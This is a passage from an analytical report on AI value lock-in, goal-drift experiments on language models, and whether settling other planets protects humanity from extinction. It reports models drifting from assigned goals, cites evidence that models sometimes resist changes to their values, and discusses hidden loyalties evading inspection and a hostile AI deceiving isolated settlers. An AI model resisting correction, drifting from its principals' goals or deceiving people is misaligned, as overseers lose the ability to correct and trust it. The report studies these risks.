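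In a second test, the models had to pursue one goal temporarily and then switch to their main one. This resembles a danger that worries many AI researchers, in which an AI starts to treat a means, such as gaining power, as an end in itself. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters on the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its new investment decisions in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, although it sometimes failed to sell all its old investments.

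Arike and colleagues then tried to find the cause. Putting a long stretch of meaningless text between the instructions and the decisions caused little drift. Replacing the model's own earlier replies with nonsense caused much more, apparently because models tend to continue the pattern of behaviour in their record. The researchers considered this evidence only suggestive.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment test with newer models and found almost no drift over 30 quarters. They then had each model continue, for ten more quarters, a run in which the weaker GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the assigned goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently followed the original instructions.

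In a harder version with a long temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated drift within ten quarters. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept shares they should have sold. Models recovered much better when Menon and colleagues ran similar tests in a simulated emergency room, where the task was to rank patients. So the amount of inherited drift depends heavily on the task.

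These results give some support to resetting AIs regularly, since models that stayed on course when they started afresh often drifted after reading another model's record. They also suggest that a supervisor that reads everything an AI has done may drift in the same way, which is a good reason to give supervisors less of the record, as *AGI and Lock-in* recommends.

But the experiments show very little about long periods. The longest runs in the 2025 study covered 74 simulated quarters, or less than 19 years, and involved little more text than a long novel. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its new investments in 240 runs, but this shows, with 95% confidence, only that its rate of such drift was below about 1.2% per run. An AI that did one such task a day for a million years would do 365 million, and at a rate of 1% it would drift in more than three million of them.

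The goals in both studies came from written instructions, whereas a benign AI would probably acquire its basic values in training. Arike and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values without being told to. If goals from training are harder to change, they might last longer, but mistakes in them would also be harder to correct.

### How much stability a benign AI needs

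Arepo's doubt was about arbitrary values, and *AGI and Lock-in* gives one reason it could be partly right. If careful moral reflection eventually leads almost everyone to similar conclusions, an institution could preserve whatever values it happened to start with only by refusing to think about certain questions. If the shared conclusions included protecting people, reflection would make a benign AI's protection more secure.

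A benign AI also doesn't have to keep all its values fixed, so the risk depends on how often its goals change in dangerous ways and how often other systems fail to stop it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance per century of a dangerous change and that the checks miss one in a thousand. The risk is then one in 100,000 per century, which gives humanity an even chance of lasting about seven million years. If one in a hundred of those changes also corrupts the checkers, the risk is about eleven times higher, and the period falls to about 630,000 years. Either period would be durable by any ordinary standard, though far short of a trillion years. No experiment has come close to measuring the real numbers.

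A guardian with a 20% chance of lasting a million years and an 80% chance of lasting only a thousand would last about 200,000 years on average. But if it failed after a thousand years, it could leave humanity worse off than if nobody had built it, because it would still have the power people had given it to protect them.

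## Whether a fixed order could withstand rivals, distance and shocks

An AI whose goals never changed could still lose power to a rival, a rebellion or a disaster. The argument for lasting lock-in therefore also assumes that nothing outside the institution overturns it. *AGI and Lock-in* defends this assumption for a "dominant institution", one whose military and economic power nobody can contest. The institution can also make as many loyal AIs as it needs and tries to keep its power for as long as possible.

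History seems to count against such permanence. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire fell to the Spanish and their native allies after about a century. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill replies that constant change in the past doesn't imply constant change in the future. A roulette ball, for example, moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot.

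A roulette ball settles because friction uses up its energy, so the comparison holds only if something is also removing the causes of historical change. MacAskill and *AGI and Lock-in* suggest several ways this could happen. One power might eliminate its rivals, the world might run out of things to invent, and better predictions might prevent leaders' mistakes. Even if no single power won, defence might become so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone else.

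### One power without rivals

Foreign countries can destabilise a government by example as well as by force. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in other countries were obviously "richer and happier". A world government would have no foreign rivals. It would also be hard to overthrow from within, because coups need the help of soldiers or police, and loyal AIs would do those jobs. Strikes would achieve little because AIs would do the workers' jobs too.

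According to the paper, the institution might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army, or leaving for parts of space it did not govern. The paper's main uncertainty is cybersecurity, because one successful hack might do worldwide damage in a highly centralised world.

Having no neighbours also means that people might not notice if a benign AI slowly became worse at its job, because they would have no better-run country to compare it with.

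Whether any one power would become dominant is also uncertain. MacAskill expects AI to make growth accelerate so sharply that a small lead becomes decisive. Suppose one country is six months behind another on the same growth path, and each country's output is inversely proportional to the time left before the date when it would, in theory, become infinite. The leader produces 1.5 times as much as its rival a year before its own date, and seven times as much a month before. But growth would reach physical limits first, and the rival might reach the same limits six months later. The leader would then have only a short time to turn its advantage into permanent control.

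Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* considers whether rapid growth could let one country dominate all others. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to 95%. But several countries might accelerate at nearly the same time, and a much poorer country could still deter a conqueror with nuclear weapons. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence. Assadi adds that human organisations have grown from small bands to superpowers, yet no state has ever ruled the whole world.

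The economist Robin Hanson is more doubtful. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he argues that lock-in would require one power with stable values to take over and impose its will everywhere forever. He thinks this is even remotely possible only through "foom", in which an AI improves itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else, and he is sceptical of that scenario.

MacAskill thinks lock-in could begin without a dominant country. A country could use AI to entrench its constitution and later become dominant, or keep a stable share of world power. Rival countries could also use a treaty-enforcing AI, if each could check that the others' military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty.

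Checking an AI for hidden loyalties could be very difficult. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software for an imaginary nuclear disarmament inspection. The code had to look legitimate to experts while secretly approving fake warheads. The winning program could accept an object containing only a tiny amount of fissile material. An AI would probably be much harder to check than a short program, unless people learn to understand what happens inside the AI.

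### When there is nothing left to invent

New technology has often changed what people value. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that farming made people more accepting of hierarchy, because larger groups had to live close together, and notes that the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Technological maturity would end such changes, because there would be no major inventions left to make. MacAskill adds that invention would become less disruptive even before then, as fewer discoveries remained.

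It is unclear how anyone would know they had reached technological maturity. A long period without discoveries might mean that nothing was left to find, or that the remaining discoveries were very difficult. An institution that had banned some kinds of research would find it especially hard to tell which.

#### Competition might choose the values

Assadi gives a reason why the end of invention could make values less secure. In his "evolutionary future", competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were sicker and more malnourished than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land, so they tended to win territorial fights. Over thousands of years, most hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming.

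Digital minds could undergo a similar change much faster, because they would be easy to copy and modify. The ones that worked hardest might multiply until they dominated the economy. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Nick Bostrom, they might stop being conscious if consciousness gave them no economic advantage. In space, groups that used all their resources to reproduce and claim territory might gradually displace groups that used some of theirs for other things.

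Assadi thinks rapid technological change currently holds this process back. Practices that give an advantage with one set of technologies may not do so with the next, so selection has little time to act. If technology stopped changing, the same practices could remain advantageous for millions of years.

Even a tiny growth advantage would then be enough for a small group to become the majority. Suppose a group starts as one person in a population of a million. It becomes the majority in about 1,400 years if it grows 1% a year faster than everyone else, and in about 138,000 years if it grows 0.01% a year faster. The smaller advantage would be almost invisible over a century, but a guardian meant to last a million years would have to prevent or counteract it.

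Assadi sees three ways to avoid an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, or a strong advantage for defence. If at least one of these is necessary, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least as high as the probability that all three are absent. Assadi gives no numbers, but suppose there is a 60% chance of no effective world government, a 70% chance of no strong coordination in that case, and a 50% chance of no strong defensive advantage if both are missing. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least 21%, leaving aside the chance of earlier extinction or AI takeover. Assadi argues that dismissing the danger therefore requires being very confident in at least one of the three.

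The safeguard also has to last. A world government that broke up after a million years would have lasted for only about a thousandth of the time complex life on Earth has left, and competition could shape the rest.

#### Why competition might not matter

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that values would probably make little difference to who wins. People with different values often work differently, but AIs with very different ultimate goals might be equally good at building factories or fighting. If one coalition were already dominant, new technology would be unlikely to favour a particular set of values so strongly that a powerless group holding those values could overthrow the coalition.

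Assadi discusses a related argument, which he traces to Shulman. A group that wanted to use its resources for something other than growth could first expand as fast as its rivals and then pursue its real aims once it was safe from them. The group would have to stay patient for a very long time and eventually become safe, and Assadi considers both uncertain.

Selection may also threaten a benign AI's main purpose less than it threatens more unusual values. Any group that wants to survive has a reason to be cautious about catastrophic weapons, so competition would not necessarily remove that caution. But a digital society could protect itself without having any reason to protect people.

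#### The limits of prediction

MacAskill expects advanced AI to make much better forecasts, so that leaders would rarely lose power by mistake and could prepare for disease, floods and droughts. Better forecasts would help most against natural dangers, which do not react to being predicted. But a rival might have an equally good forecasting system and deliberately do something unexpected.

Some things may also be unpredictable however capable the AI is. *AGI and Lock-in* itself treats the weather and the exact DNA of future people as effectively random, even for an observer who had watched millions of similar civilisations. Small random events could affect who invents something or who leads a rebellion, so the institution would need to be able to survive surprises as well as prevent them.

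### Defence and distance

If no hegemon forms, a strong advantage for defence might still keep values in place, because each power could hold its own territory. Past defensive advantages, such as those from castles and trenches, lasted only until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks widespread settlement of space could make such an advantage permanent. If nobody could conquer a defended star system, its first owners could keep it for as long as they wanted, and the original distribution of star systems would strongly influence who held power from then on.

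That distribution might happen soon after an AI-driven burst of technological progress. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If star systems went to whoever arrived first, the groups that were most powerful at the time would keep their power, and if the systems were auctioned, the richest groups would keep theirs.

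Assadi finds it unclear whether the most advanced technology will favour defence. He compares protected star systems to the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where hunter-gatherers kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Ships did eventually arrive, so such protection can end.

If defence has the advantage, a benign AI could hold its own star system but, unlike a hegemon, could not intervene in others. If distant settlers started to build something that could endanger everyone, their defences would keep the AI from stopping them.

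#### Supervising settlements light-years away

The nearest star to the Sun is a little over four light-years away, so anyone there would wait more than eight years for a reply from Earth. An exchange of messages across the Milky Way would take about 200,000 years. A central AI could not approve urgent decisions over such distances or quickly correct an AI whose goals had changed.

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes that every expedition carry its own copy of the institution's values. If each copy stayed the same, distant settlements would remain loyal without instructions from Earth. Settlements might still develop different methods, so they would also carry a fixed procedure agreed in advance for resolving differences when they met. MacAskill similarly imagines small spacecraft carrying an AGI and tiny robots, which would build an industrial base on arrival and radio telescopes to receive further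 instructions.

Sending the enforcing AI along solves the problem of delay only if the AI is reliable when it leaves and can correct itself afterwards. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, the institution would prefer one central body to interpret complex values, because different AIs might come to understand them slightly differently and end up in conflict. Distance would make central interpretation impractical.

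More settlements also mean more chances of failure. The Milky Way contains at least 100 billion stars. If a guardian AI at each one had a one-in-a-million chance of lasting failure, about 100,000 star systems would have an AI that no longer served its original purpose. If defence had a strong advantage, those AIs could not conquer their neighbours, but the neighbours could not remove them either.

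An institution could reduce these problems by staying small. Finnveden and his colleagues point out that a civilisation that only wanted to survive the end of the Earth could settle a few nearby star systems and stay in contact with them. Unless it had already claimed all the space other people could reach, it would still have to stop them from leaving, because one unauthorised ship could start a civilisation that later became a threat. *AGI and Lock-in* also counts the scattering of independent groups too far apart ever to coordinate as a lock-in event, because it makes the absence of any central authority permanent.

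### Ten secure years, then twenty

MacAskill argues that lock-in could begin before very advanced technology exists. Like the dictator in *Beyond Existential Risk*, a world government could use 10 secure years to gain another 20, then those 20 to gain another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The government's control could also grow over time. It might begin by keeping itself in office and only later make particular laws permanent.

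MacAskill thinks many rulers would try to make their values permanent. One of his examples is Pope Innocent III's thirteenth-century crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Mary I of England, another of his examples, failed. She burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but a few years later she died and her successor, Elizabeth I, who disagreed with her, banned it. MacAskill argues that immortality or designed successors could prevent such reversals.

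He even suggests that the American founders may already have succeeded. The liberal values in their constitution have lasted in recognisable form for over 250 years, and could become permanent if the United States builds superintelligence first and bases AI-enforced institutions on them. This is possible, but it is easy to pick out a lasting constitution in hindsight. France adopted four constitutions between 1791 and 1799, and none survived. Any long-lived order needs good luck early on, while it still depends on ordinary politics.

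#### Why the chance of failure has to keep falling

An order with the same chance of failing every year will eventually fail, however small that chance is. Escape velocity could avoid this because each stage is twice as long as the one before. If the chance of failure per stage stays the same, the chance per year halves from one stage to the next.

The table compares an order that has a 1% chance of failing every ten years with two orders whose first stage lasts ten years and whose later stages each last twice as long as the one before. The figures for those two orders cover the time up to the end of the stage in progress.

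| Time | 1% chance of failure per decade | 1% per doubling stage | 10% per doubling stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 37% survive | 93% | 48% |
| 1 million years | Effectively 0 | 84% | 17% |
| 1 billion years | Effectively 0 | 76% | 6% |
| 1 trillion years | Effectively 0 | 69% | 2% |

Escape velocity is therefore a serious reply to the claim that every order must soon collapse. An order with a 1% chance of failing in each stage would probably last a trillion years. But its annual risk of failure would have to become extraordinarily low. The stage that takes it past a billion years lasts about 670 million years, so a 1% chance of failure over that stage is about 1.5 in 100 billion per year.

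Even this order would eventually fail if its risk of failure stayed the same in every stage, because the number of stages has no limit. To have a good chance of lasting forever, it would also need that risk to fall from one stage to the next. If the risk was 1% in the first stage and halved in each later one, the total risk of failure would be about 2%.

An institution might reduce its own mistakes in this way, but not necessarily dangers outside its control. Suppose one such danger has a constant one in a billion chance per year of destroying the order. The order would have a 37% chance of surviving a billion years and less than a one in 20,000 chance of surviving ten billion, however well it managed everything else.

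MacAskill also compares history to a ball that rolls over hills and comes to rest in a valley. The ball stays there if nothing disturbs it, but if random knocks keep hitting it, one will eventually be strong enough to push it out. A deeper valley can delay this for an enormously long time, which may be all that defenders of lock-in need.

#### Aliens and unknown physics

Finnveden and his colleagues think aliens are the most likely cause of a dominant institution's failure over billions of years. An alien civilisation could be at least as powerful as the institution when they first met. The paper cites models of how civilisations spread to argue that the first sighting is probably billions of years away, even if aliens are fairly common. Hanson expects competition in roughly a billion years from "grabby" aliens, his term for civilisations that expand rapidly and take over the space they reach.

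MacAskill thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life remained on Earth. If he is right, a civilisation that survived on Earth and spread outwards would also have a substantial chance of meeting aliens. Its values could survive the meeting if neither side could conquer the other's territory. New arrivals would eventually stop being a concern, because in about 150 billion years, according to *AGI and Lock-in*, the expansion of the universe will have put all but a few dozen nearby galaxies out of reach.

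A trillion years is also more than 70 times the present age of the universe. Standard cosmology predicts no event in that time that would destroy everything, but scientists have studied the universe for only a few hundred years. The universe's survival so far cannot rule out an unknown event with a one in ten billion chance per year. Such an event would almost certainly happen within a trillion years, but would have had only about a 75% chance of happening by now, so the fact that it hasn't happened is only weak evidence that the risk doesn't exist.

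#### One lock-in after another

Long periods also give people more opportunities to create a lasting order. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that if a society has some fixed chance per year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. This is a good argument that lock-in will happen at some point, but it does not show that the first order will last.

Suppose a free society has a 1% chance per century of entering a locked-in order, and each order has a 0.01% chance per century of breaking down. The world would be in a locked-in state about 99% of the time. Each order would last a million years on average, so a billion years would contain about a thousand of them, possibly with very different values. If each order had a 1% chance of destroying humanity, humanity's chance of surviving the billion years would be about 0.005%.

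### How much this century might settle

MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the present uncertainty about how valuable the future will be, measured as variance. He attributes most of this reduction to causes such as AI-enforced institutions, the concentration of power and the division of space, rather than to human extinction or AI taking power from people.

Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. If an event this century changes the probability of the better outcome to either 79% or 21%, the variance falls by about a third. The event would be one of the most important in history, but the final result would still be far from certain.

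Someone can therefore accept the estimate and still have considerable doubt about lock-in. It leaves two thirds of the variance in place and does not imply that anyone will fix a complete set of values. It also does not show whether the change will be good, since a permanent dictatorship would reduce variance just as a reliable benign AI would.

MacAskill presents the figure as his own view, and it depends on other uncertain judgements. He thinks AGI is very likely this century, and that an explosion in technology and industry will more likely than not follow. Someone who expected slower growth, or thought later competition would undo this century's decisions, would give a much smaller figure.

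### Three claims a sceptic might deny

Doubts about lock-in are easier to assess if we separate three claims. The weakest is that some important feature of civilisation could become very hard to change. A stronger claim is that people could choose almost any values and lock them in. The strongest is that the chosen values could then last for billions of years.

Very few of the doubts apply to the weakest claim. Human extinction would be a lock-in, and so would a permanent scattering of civilisations across space. Assadi's evolutionary future might be one too, because he thinks competition could settle into an equilibrium that lasts indefinitely. But he questions whether anyone would have chosen that equilibrium. He leaves open whether humanity will choose its future, and accepts that AGI might let it do so.

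Hanson doubts that any one power will dominate in the way MacAskill's argument seems to him to require. Even if one did control Earth's civilisation for a very long time, he thinks it would face alien competitors in about a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue here". His point about aliens doesn't rule out an order that lasts hundreds of millions of years.

Finnveden and his colleagues defend all three claims, but with less confidence for longer periods. They also accept that the second claim would fail wherever moral reflection led institutions to similar values.

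Arepo doubted the two stronger claims in combination, that an AI could preserve arbitrary values and that it could do so on cosmic timescales. Arepo evidently accepts that some lock-in is possible, because the argument for settling other planets explicitly assumes that AI has not locked in a utopia or a dystopia. In the comment, Arepo does not say whether an AI could preserve arbitrary values for ten thousand years, or a widely shared aim, such as preventing extinction, for much longer.

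On the evidence here, Arepo's scepticism is reasonable for periods of billions of years. Nobody knows how to estimate the chance of meeting aliens or of an unknown physical event, and over that long even a very small constant chance would be decisive. The scepticism is less convincing for a few million years on Earth, where an institution could avoid operating across interstellar distances and would probably meet no aliens. The main doubts over that period are whether one power, or a group of cooperating powers, could gain secure control, and whether it could prevent competition from slowly changing who held that control.

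## How far living on many planets spreads the risk

Arepo's own candidate, settling many planets, does not need any one power to stay in control. If a disaster kills everyone on one planet, people on the others can carry on and perhaps resettle it. Nobody has to foresee the disaster or agree on how to prevent it. This works only if the disaster does not reach every planet.

### Arepo's formula

Arepo suggested that the chance of extinction might be

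*a*(1 − *b*)^(*p* − 1).

Here *p* is the number of planets people live on, *a* is the chance of extinction for a civilisation with one planet, and *b* is the fraction of the remaining risk that each extra planet removes. If *a* is 10% and *b* is one half, a second planet lowers the risk to 5%, a third to 2.5%, and ten planets leave a risk of about 0.02%. If every disaster kills everyone everywhere, *b* is zero and extra planets make no difference.

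Arepo's cap of one half on *b*, meant for planets whose fates are completely independent, is wrong in general. Suppose each planet has a probability *q* of losing its whole population in a given century. If the planets are independent, the chance that all of them do so is *q*^*p*. Arepo's formula gives the same answer only if *a* equals *q* and *b* equals 1 − *q*. With *q* at 10%, *b* is 0.9, and each extra planet makes extinction ten times less likely. Five independent planets would have a one in 100,000 chance of all dying out, while Arepo's formula with *b* at one half gives about one in 160.

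A cap of one half is correct only if each planet is as likely to die out as to survive. The cap understates how much independent settlements would help if the risk is lower, and overstates it if the risk is higher. With *q* at 80%, for example, even full independence gives a *b* of only 0.2.

A bigger problem is that *b* stays the same however many planets there are, so the risk always approaches zero as planets are added. Arepo recognised that this assumption would fail if some technology could destroy everything or if nobody could stop a hostile AI, but the formula has no term for such dangers. The extensions below add one and allow for settlements that die out and get replaced. The calculations are this report's own, and most of their numbers are invented.

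### Dangers that all settlements share

A common-cause risk is a danger that can destroy all settlements in one event or by spreading among them. Let *c* be the chance of such a catastrophe in a given century. If it doesn't happen, each planet still has an independent chance *q* of dying out. The total chance of extinction is then

*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*^*p*.

With *q* at 10%, the formula gives these risks per century.

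| Common-cause risk | 1 planet | 2 planets | 3 planets | 10 planets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 2.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 6.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |

When the common-cause risk is 1%, a second planet removes more than four fifths of the total risk. A third removes most of the remaining risk that extra planets can remove, and further planets make almost no difference. No number of planets can remove more than 91% of the original risk. More generally, settlement can cut extinction risk by half or more only if common causes make up less than half of it.

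Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, sets out the reasoning for settlement. To cause extinction, an event has to affect every pocket of humanity. Settlement makes this much less likely by creating pockets that are "catastrophe independent", meaning that a catastrophe in one does not necessarily cause a catastrophe in another.

This condition is much weaker than the independence required for *q*^*p*. If every catastrophe that killed everyone on Earth had a 90% chance of spreading to Mars, the two planets would still be independent in Gottlieb's sense, but the settlement on Mars would remove only a tenth of the risk. Gottlieb accepts that the dangers to different settlements may be correlated, depending on how far apart the settlements are. Following Ord, he concludes that settlement removes only the uncorrelated part of the total risk.

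### Why people have to replace lost settlements

The formula covers a single century and assumes that all *p* planets are inhabited at the start. Over longer periods, the number of settlements will fall unless people establish new ones.

Suppose ten settlements each last 1,000 years on average, and nobody replaces those that die out. With ten at risk, the first loss comes after about 100 years on average. The next takes about 111 years, because only nine remain, and the last settlement survives alone for another 1,000 years. Adding up these periods gives

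1,000 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 2,900 years.

Ten settlements therefore last only about three times as long as one, and even a million would last only about 14,400 years. The chance of losing all ten in the first century is less than one in ten billion, but the chance that any of them survives 10,000 years is about one in 2,200.

The result is completely different if settlements found new ones. Let each settlement found others at an average rate *λ* and die out at an average rate *μ*, and let *x* be the chance that a single settlement and all its descendants eventually disappear. The first thing that happens to the settlement is either that it dies out, with probability *μ*/(*λ* + *μ*), or that it founds another. In the second case there are two settlements, and both lines have to disappear. So

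*x* = *μ*/(*λ* + *μ*) + *x*² × *λ*/(*λ* + *μ*).

If *λ* is greater than *μ*, the solution is *x* = *μ*/*λ*. With *n* settlements at the start, the chance that all their lines eventually die out is (*μ*/*λ*)^*n*. For ten settlements that found new ones twice as fast as they die out, this chance is about one in 1,000. That figure covers all future time, because extinction becomes less and less likely as the number of settlements grows.

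If the founding rate is only 10% higher than the death rate, a civilization that starts with ten settlements has a 39% chance of eventually dying out, but one that starts with 100 has about a one in 14,000 chance. If the founding rate is no higher than the death rate, the civilization will eventually die out, however many settlements it starts with.

Endless growth isn't essential if people can rebuild quickly. Suppose there are ten habitable sites, each with a 10% chance of losing its people in a century, and survivors always refill the empty ones before the next century begins. Humanity then dies out only if all ten sites fail in the same century. The chance of that is one in ten billion, so humanity would last a trillion years on average. Assuming that survivors always refill the empty sites in time is demanding, because a single surviving settlement might have to resettle nine others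 within a hundred years.

Neither growth nor rebuilding helps against a common cause. With *c* at 1% per century, humanity would last at most 10,000 years on average, however many settlements it had. But a civilisation that keeps spreading might lower *c* over time, because a catastrophe would have to reach further to destroy every settlement. How much *c* would fall depends on the kind of danger.

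### Thorstad's case against settlement as a solution

Thorstad accepts that settlement would protect people from some dangers, but argues that these are mostly the small ones. His 2022 essay divides Ord's estimates of human-made risk into two groups. Settling nearby planets would clearly help with the first, which includes nuclear war and climate change. Ord gives each of these dangers a one in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century. Settlement would help much less with the second group, which includes AI at one in ten and engineered pandemics at one in 30. Even if settlement removed all the risk from nuclear war, climate change and natural events, Ord's estimate of total risk, one in six, would fall by only about one part in 80.

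Ord's numbers give a similar result in the common-cause formula. If hostile AI could kill people on every planet, *c* would be at least 10%, and settlement could lower the total risk by no more than 40%. If engineered pandemics could also reach every planet, the limit would fall to about 20%. Neither reduction would be drastic.

Thorstad sets a much higher standard than halving the risk. He asks whether settlement could end the time of perils soon enough, and lower risk enough, to give today's risk reduction astronomical value. That would require the larger dangers to become 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller within ten to twenty centuries at most. People on Mars would have to survive at least 999 out of every 1,000 catastrophes that killed everyone on Earth. He finds that hard to believe, and he is surely right, at least about AI. But a settlement that survived only half of those catastrophes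 would still halve the risk of extinction.

Greater distances would protect people better. The astronomer Milan Ćirković points out that if nothing can travel faster than light, a civilisation spread over many light years might have years to prepare for a danger coming from another star. *High risk, low reward* replies that people will not spread that far for many millennia. At a constant risk of 20% per century, humanity has only about a 1% chance of lasting twenty centuries, so this protection would probably come too late. If the risk is 1% per century, that chance rises to 82%, and the delay is less of a worry.

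A defender of settlement raised two other points in the comments below Thorstad's essay. The first was that a nuclear war or another disaster from the first group might destroy civilisation without killing everyone, and the survivors might never rebuild it. If there were a 10% chance of such a collapse in a century, and a tenth of collapses were permanent, the risk of permanent collapse would be 1%, ten times Ord's figure for nuclear war. Ord's estimates already include permanent collapse, so this is an argument that some of them are too low. Thorstad agreed that settlement would help a great deal with disasters that fall short of extinction.

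The defender was also the commenter who saw hostile AI as largely a one-off risk. On that view, if people survive the arrival of AI, settlement would remove a larger share of the remaining risk. Thorstad gives Ord's estimates as 10% for AI and a total of 8.6% for pandemics, unforeseen dangers and other human-made risks. If settlement halved the 8.6% but did not reduce the risk from AI, it would remove about 23% of the combined risk before AI arrived and 50% of the remaining risk afterwards.

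### Rendall's reply, and how well distance blocks each danger

Matthew Rendall (2024) answered Thorstad in *Space settlement and the time of perils*. He accepts that many settlements, perhaps most, would remain vulnerable, but doubts that all of them would. If there were enough settlements, only a minority would have to survive for humanity to have a long future. His main reasons are that distance would make war between planets difficult and often pointless, and that some settlements would deliberately cut themselves off from the rest.

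The table gives a rough judgement of how much settlement would help with each danger, assuming that the settlements can survive without Earth.

| Danger | Protection from settlements in the Solar System | Protection from settlements around other stars |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Almost complete | Almost complete |
| Nuclear war | Good, unless settlements are targets | Very good |
| Engineered pandemics | Good against accidents, uncertain against deliberate attack | Good |
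| Hostile AI | Weak | Uncertain |
| Persuasive ideas | Weak without isolation | Weak without isolation |
| Vacuum decay | None | None for many billions of years |

#### Asteroids and other natural events

Settlement protects best against asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and other events that affect one planet at a time. *High risk, low reward* calls it exceedingly unlikely that such events would strike two planets in quick succession. A few natural dangers could affect several planets at once. For example, a star exploding close enough to harm life on Earth could also harm people elsewhere in the Solar System, and only settlements much further away would be safe.

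#### Nuclear war

A nuclear war on Earth would not produce fallout or a nuclear winter on Mars, but countries at war might also attack each other's settlements. The political scientist Daniel Deudney has warned that the inner Solar System could come to resemble the Polynesian islands, "with hydrogen bombs". Rendall replies that such weapons matter less if they take a long time to arrive, because the people under attack can prepare.

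He also thinks distance removes reasons to fight. He suggests that Bolivia and Bhutan do not go to war because they have so little to do with each other. He mentions a theory that barriers such as the Amazon have helped keep peace in South America by giving countries fewer reasons to fight as well as making war harder to wage.

His comparison with Europe and the Americas, where the ocean between them once made war pointless, shows the limits of this argument. Once Europeans had ships that could cross it, they conquered most of the Americas. Distance protects people only while travel is difficult, and settlers would belong to a civilisation that knew how to reach other planets.

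Beams of energy would arrive much faster than missiles. Deudney thinks giant lasers might strike targets across the inner Solar System about as quickly as ballistic missiles now cross the Earth, though not targets farther away. A commenter on Rendall's essay cited an estimate that lasers are effective only within about one light-second of a target that can react, and Mars is always at least about three light-minutes from Earth. But a settlement can't move out of the way, so lasers could be effective against it from much farther away, and its people would have to rely on mirrors, shelters or warning of the weapon's construction.

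Rendall adds that most scholars who find it useful to compare attack and defence think defence usually has the advantage. He acknowledges that not all scholars agree such a balance can be identified, and their evidence comes from wars on Earth.

#### Engineered pandemics

Space travel is slow enough to work as a quarantine. In 1969 the Mariner 7 probe took 128 days to reach Mars, according to Gottlieb, and most infections would make people ill well before such a journey ended. Settlers would also live behind airlocks and monitor their air closely. Thorstad thinks there is a good chance that COVID-19 would never have reached Mars. One reader of his essay argued that settlement would probably eliminate the danger from diseases accidentally released from laboratories, but another doubted that Mars was far enough away.

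Thorstad's hardest case is again the virus that spreads silently and kills only after infecting everyone. He asks how sure anyone can be that its makers, if they could infect every person on Earth, couldn't also infect a few travellers to Mars. The defender of settlement replied that more settlements would give people more time to find the virus, since its makers would have to wait until it had reached every settlement.

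Suppose monitors have a 20% chance each year of discovering a virus released in an attack. A virus that needs two years to infect everyone on Earth has a 64% chance of escaping notice, but that chance falls to 11% if it needs ten years to reach every settlement. Extra settlements could therefore make the attack about six times less likely to succeed, even though none of them is immune.

The attackers could avoid the journey by sending the virus's genetic sequence to accomplices on other planets who could make the virus. Rendall points out that this requires someone there to receive the sequence and use it. A settlement that controlled its laboratories carefully might stop them, but attackers who wanted to kill everyone could plant accomplices among the settlers before they left.

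#### Hostile AI

Ord thinks the danger from unaligned AI is almost completely correlated across planets, so if it affects one, it will probably affect all. Thorstad likewise finds it hard to imagine a superintelligent machine that controls all life on Earth but can't defeat "a few stubborn Martian colonists".

Rendall objects that an AI can't transmit itself to another planet unless somebody there receives the transmission. People who settle a new planet for religious or moral reasons, or to protect humanity, might refuse all contact. He admits that some settlers would probably get around such a ban, since even twentieth-century dictatorships couldn't stop everyone from listening to foreign radio, and a superintelligence might be very good at tricking people into making contact. Some settlements might use their own superintelligent AI to keep the other one out.

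One commenter replied that a hostile AI wouldn't need a receiver, because it could send an armed probe. Sending a probe is far easier than sending settlers, and today's spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Settlements on other planets would also be more fragile than cities on Earth.

Rendall thought that an AI would need strange motives to attack isolated settlements and that settlers might see a probe coming. The commenter answered that the same question of motive arises on Earth. An AI that killed people in remote places there to take all available resources for computing would have the same reason to go to Pluto.

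The commenter's reply is convincing for settlements within the Solar System. An AI able to overcome eight billion people and their armies could probably also overcome a settlement on Pluto. Rendall's argument is stronger for an AI that takes control of Earth without wanting to kill everyone, and the commenter thought it very unlikely that every misaligned AI would hunt down the last survivors.

Having many isolated settlements helps less than it might seem, because one hostile AI could threaten all of them. Suppose such an AI kills everyone on Earth, and each of ten settlements has a 20% chance of surviving. If those chances are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one survives. But suppose there is a 70% chance that the AI is able and willing to reach every settlement, in which case none survives. If each settlement otherwise has an independent 20% chance, the chance that at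 least one survives falls to 27%.

#### Persuasive ideas

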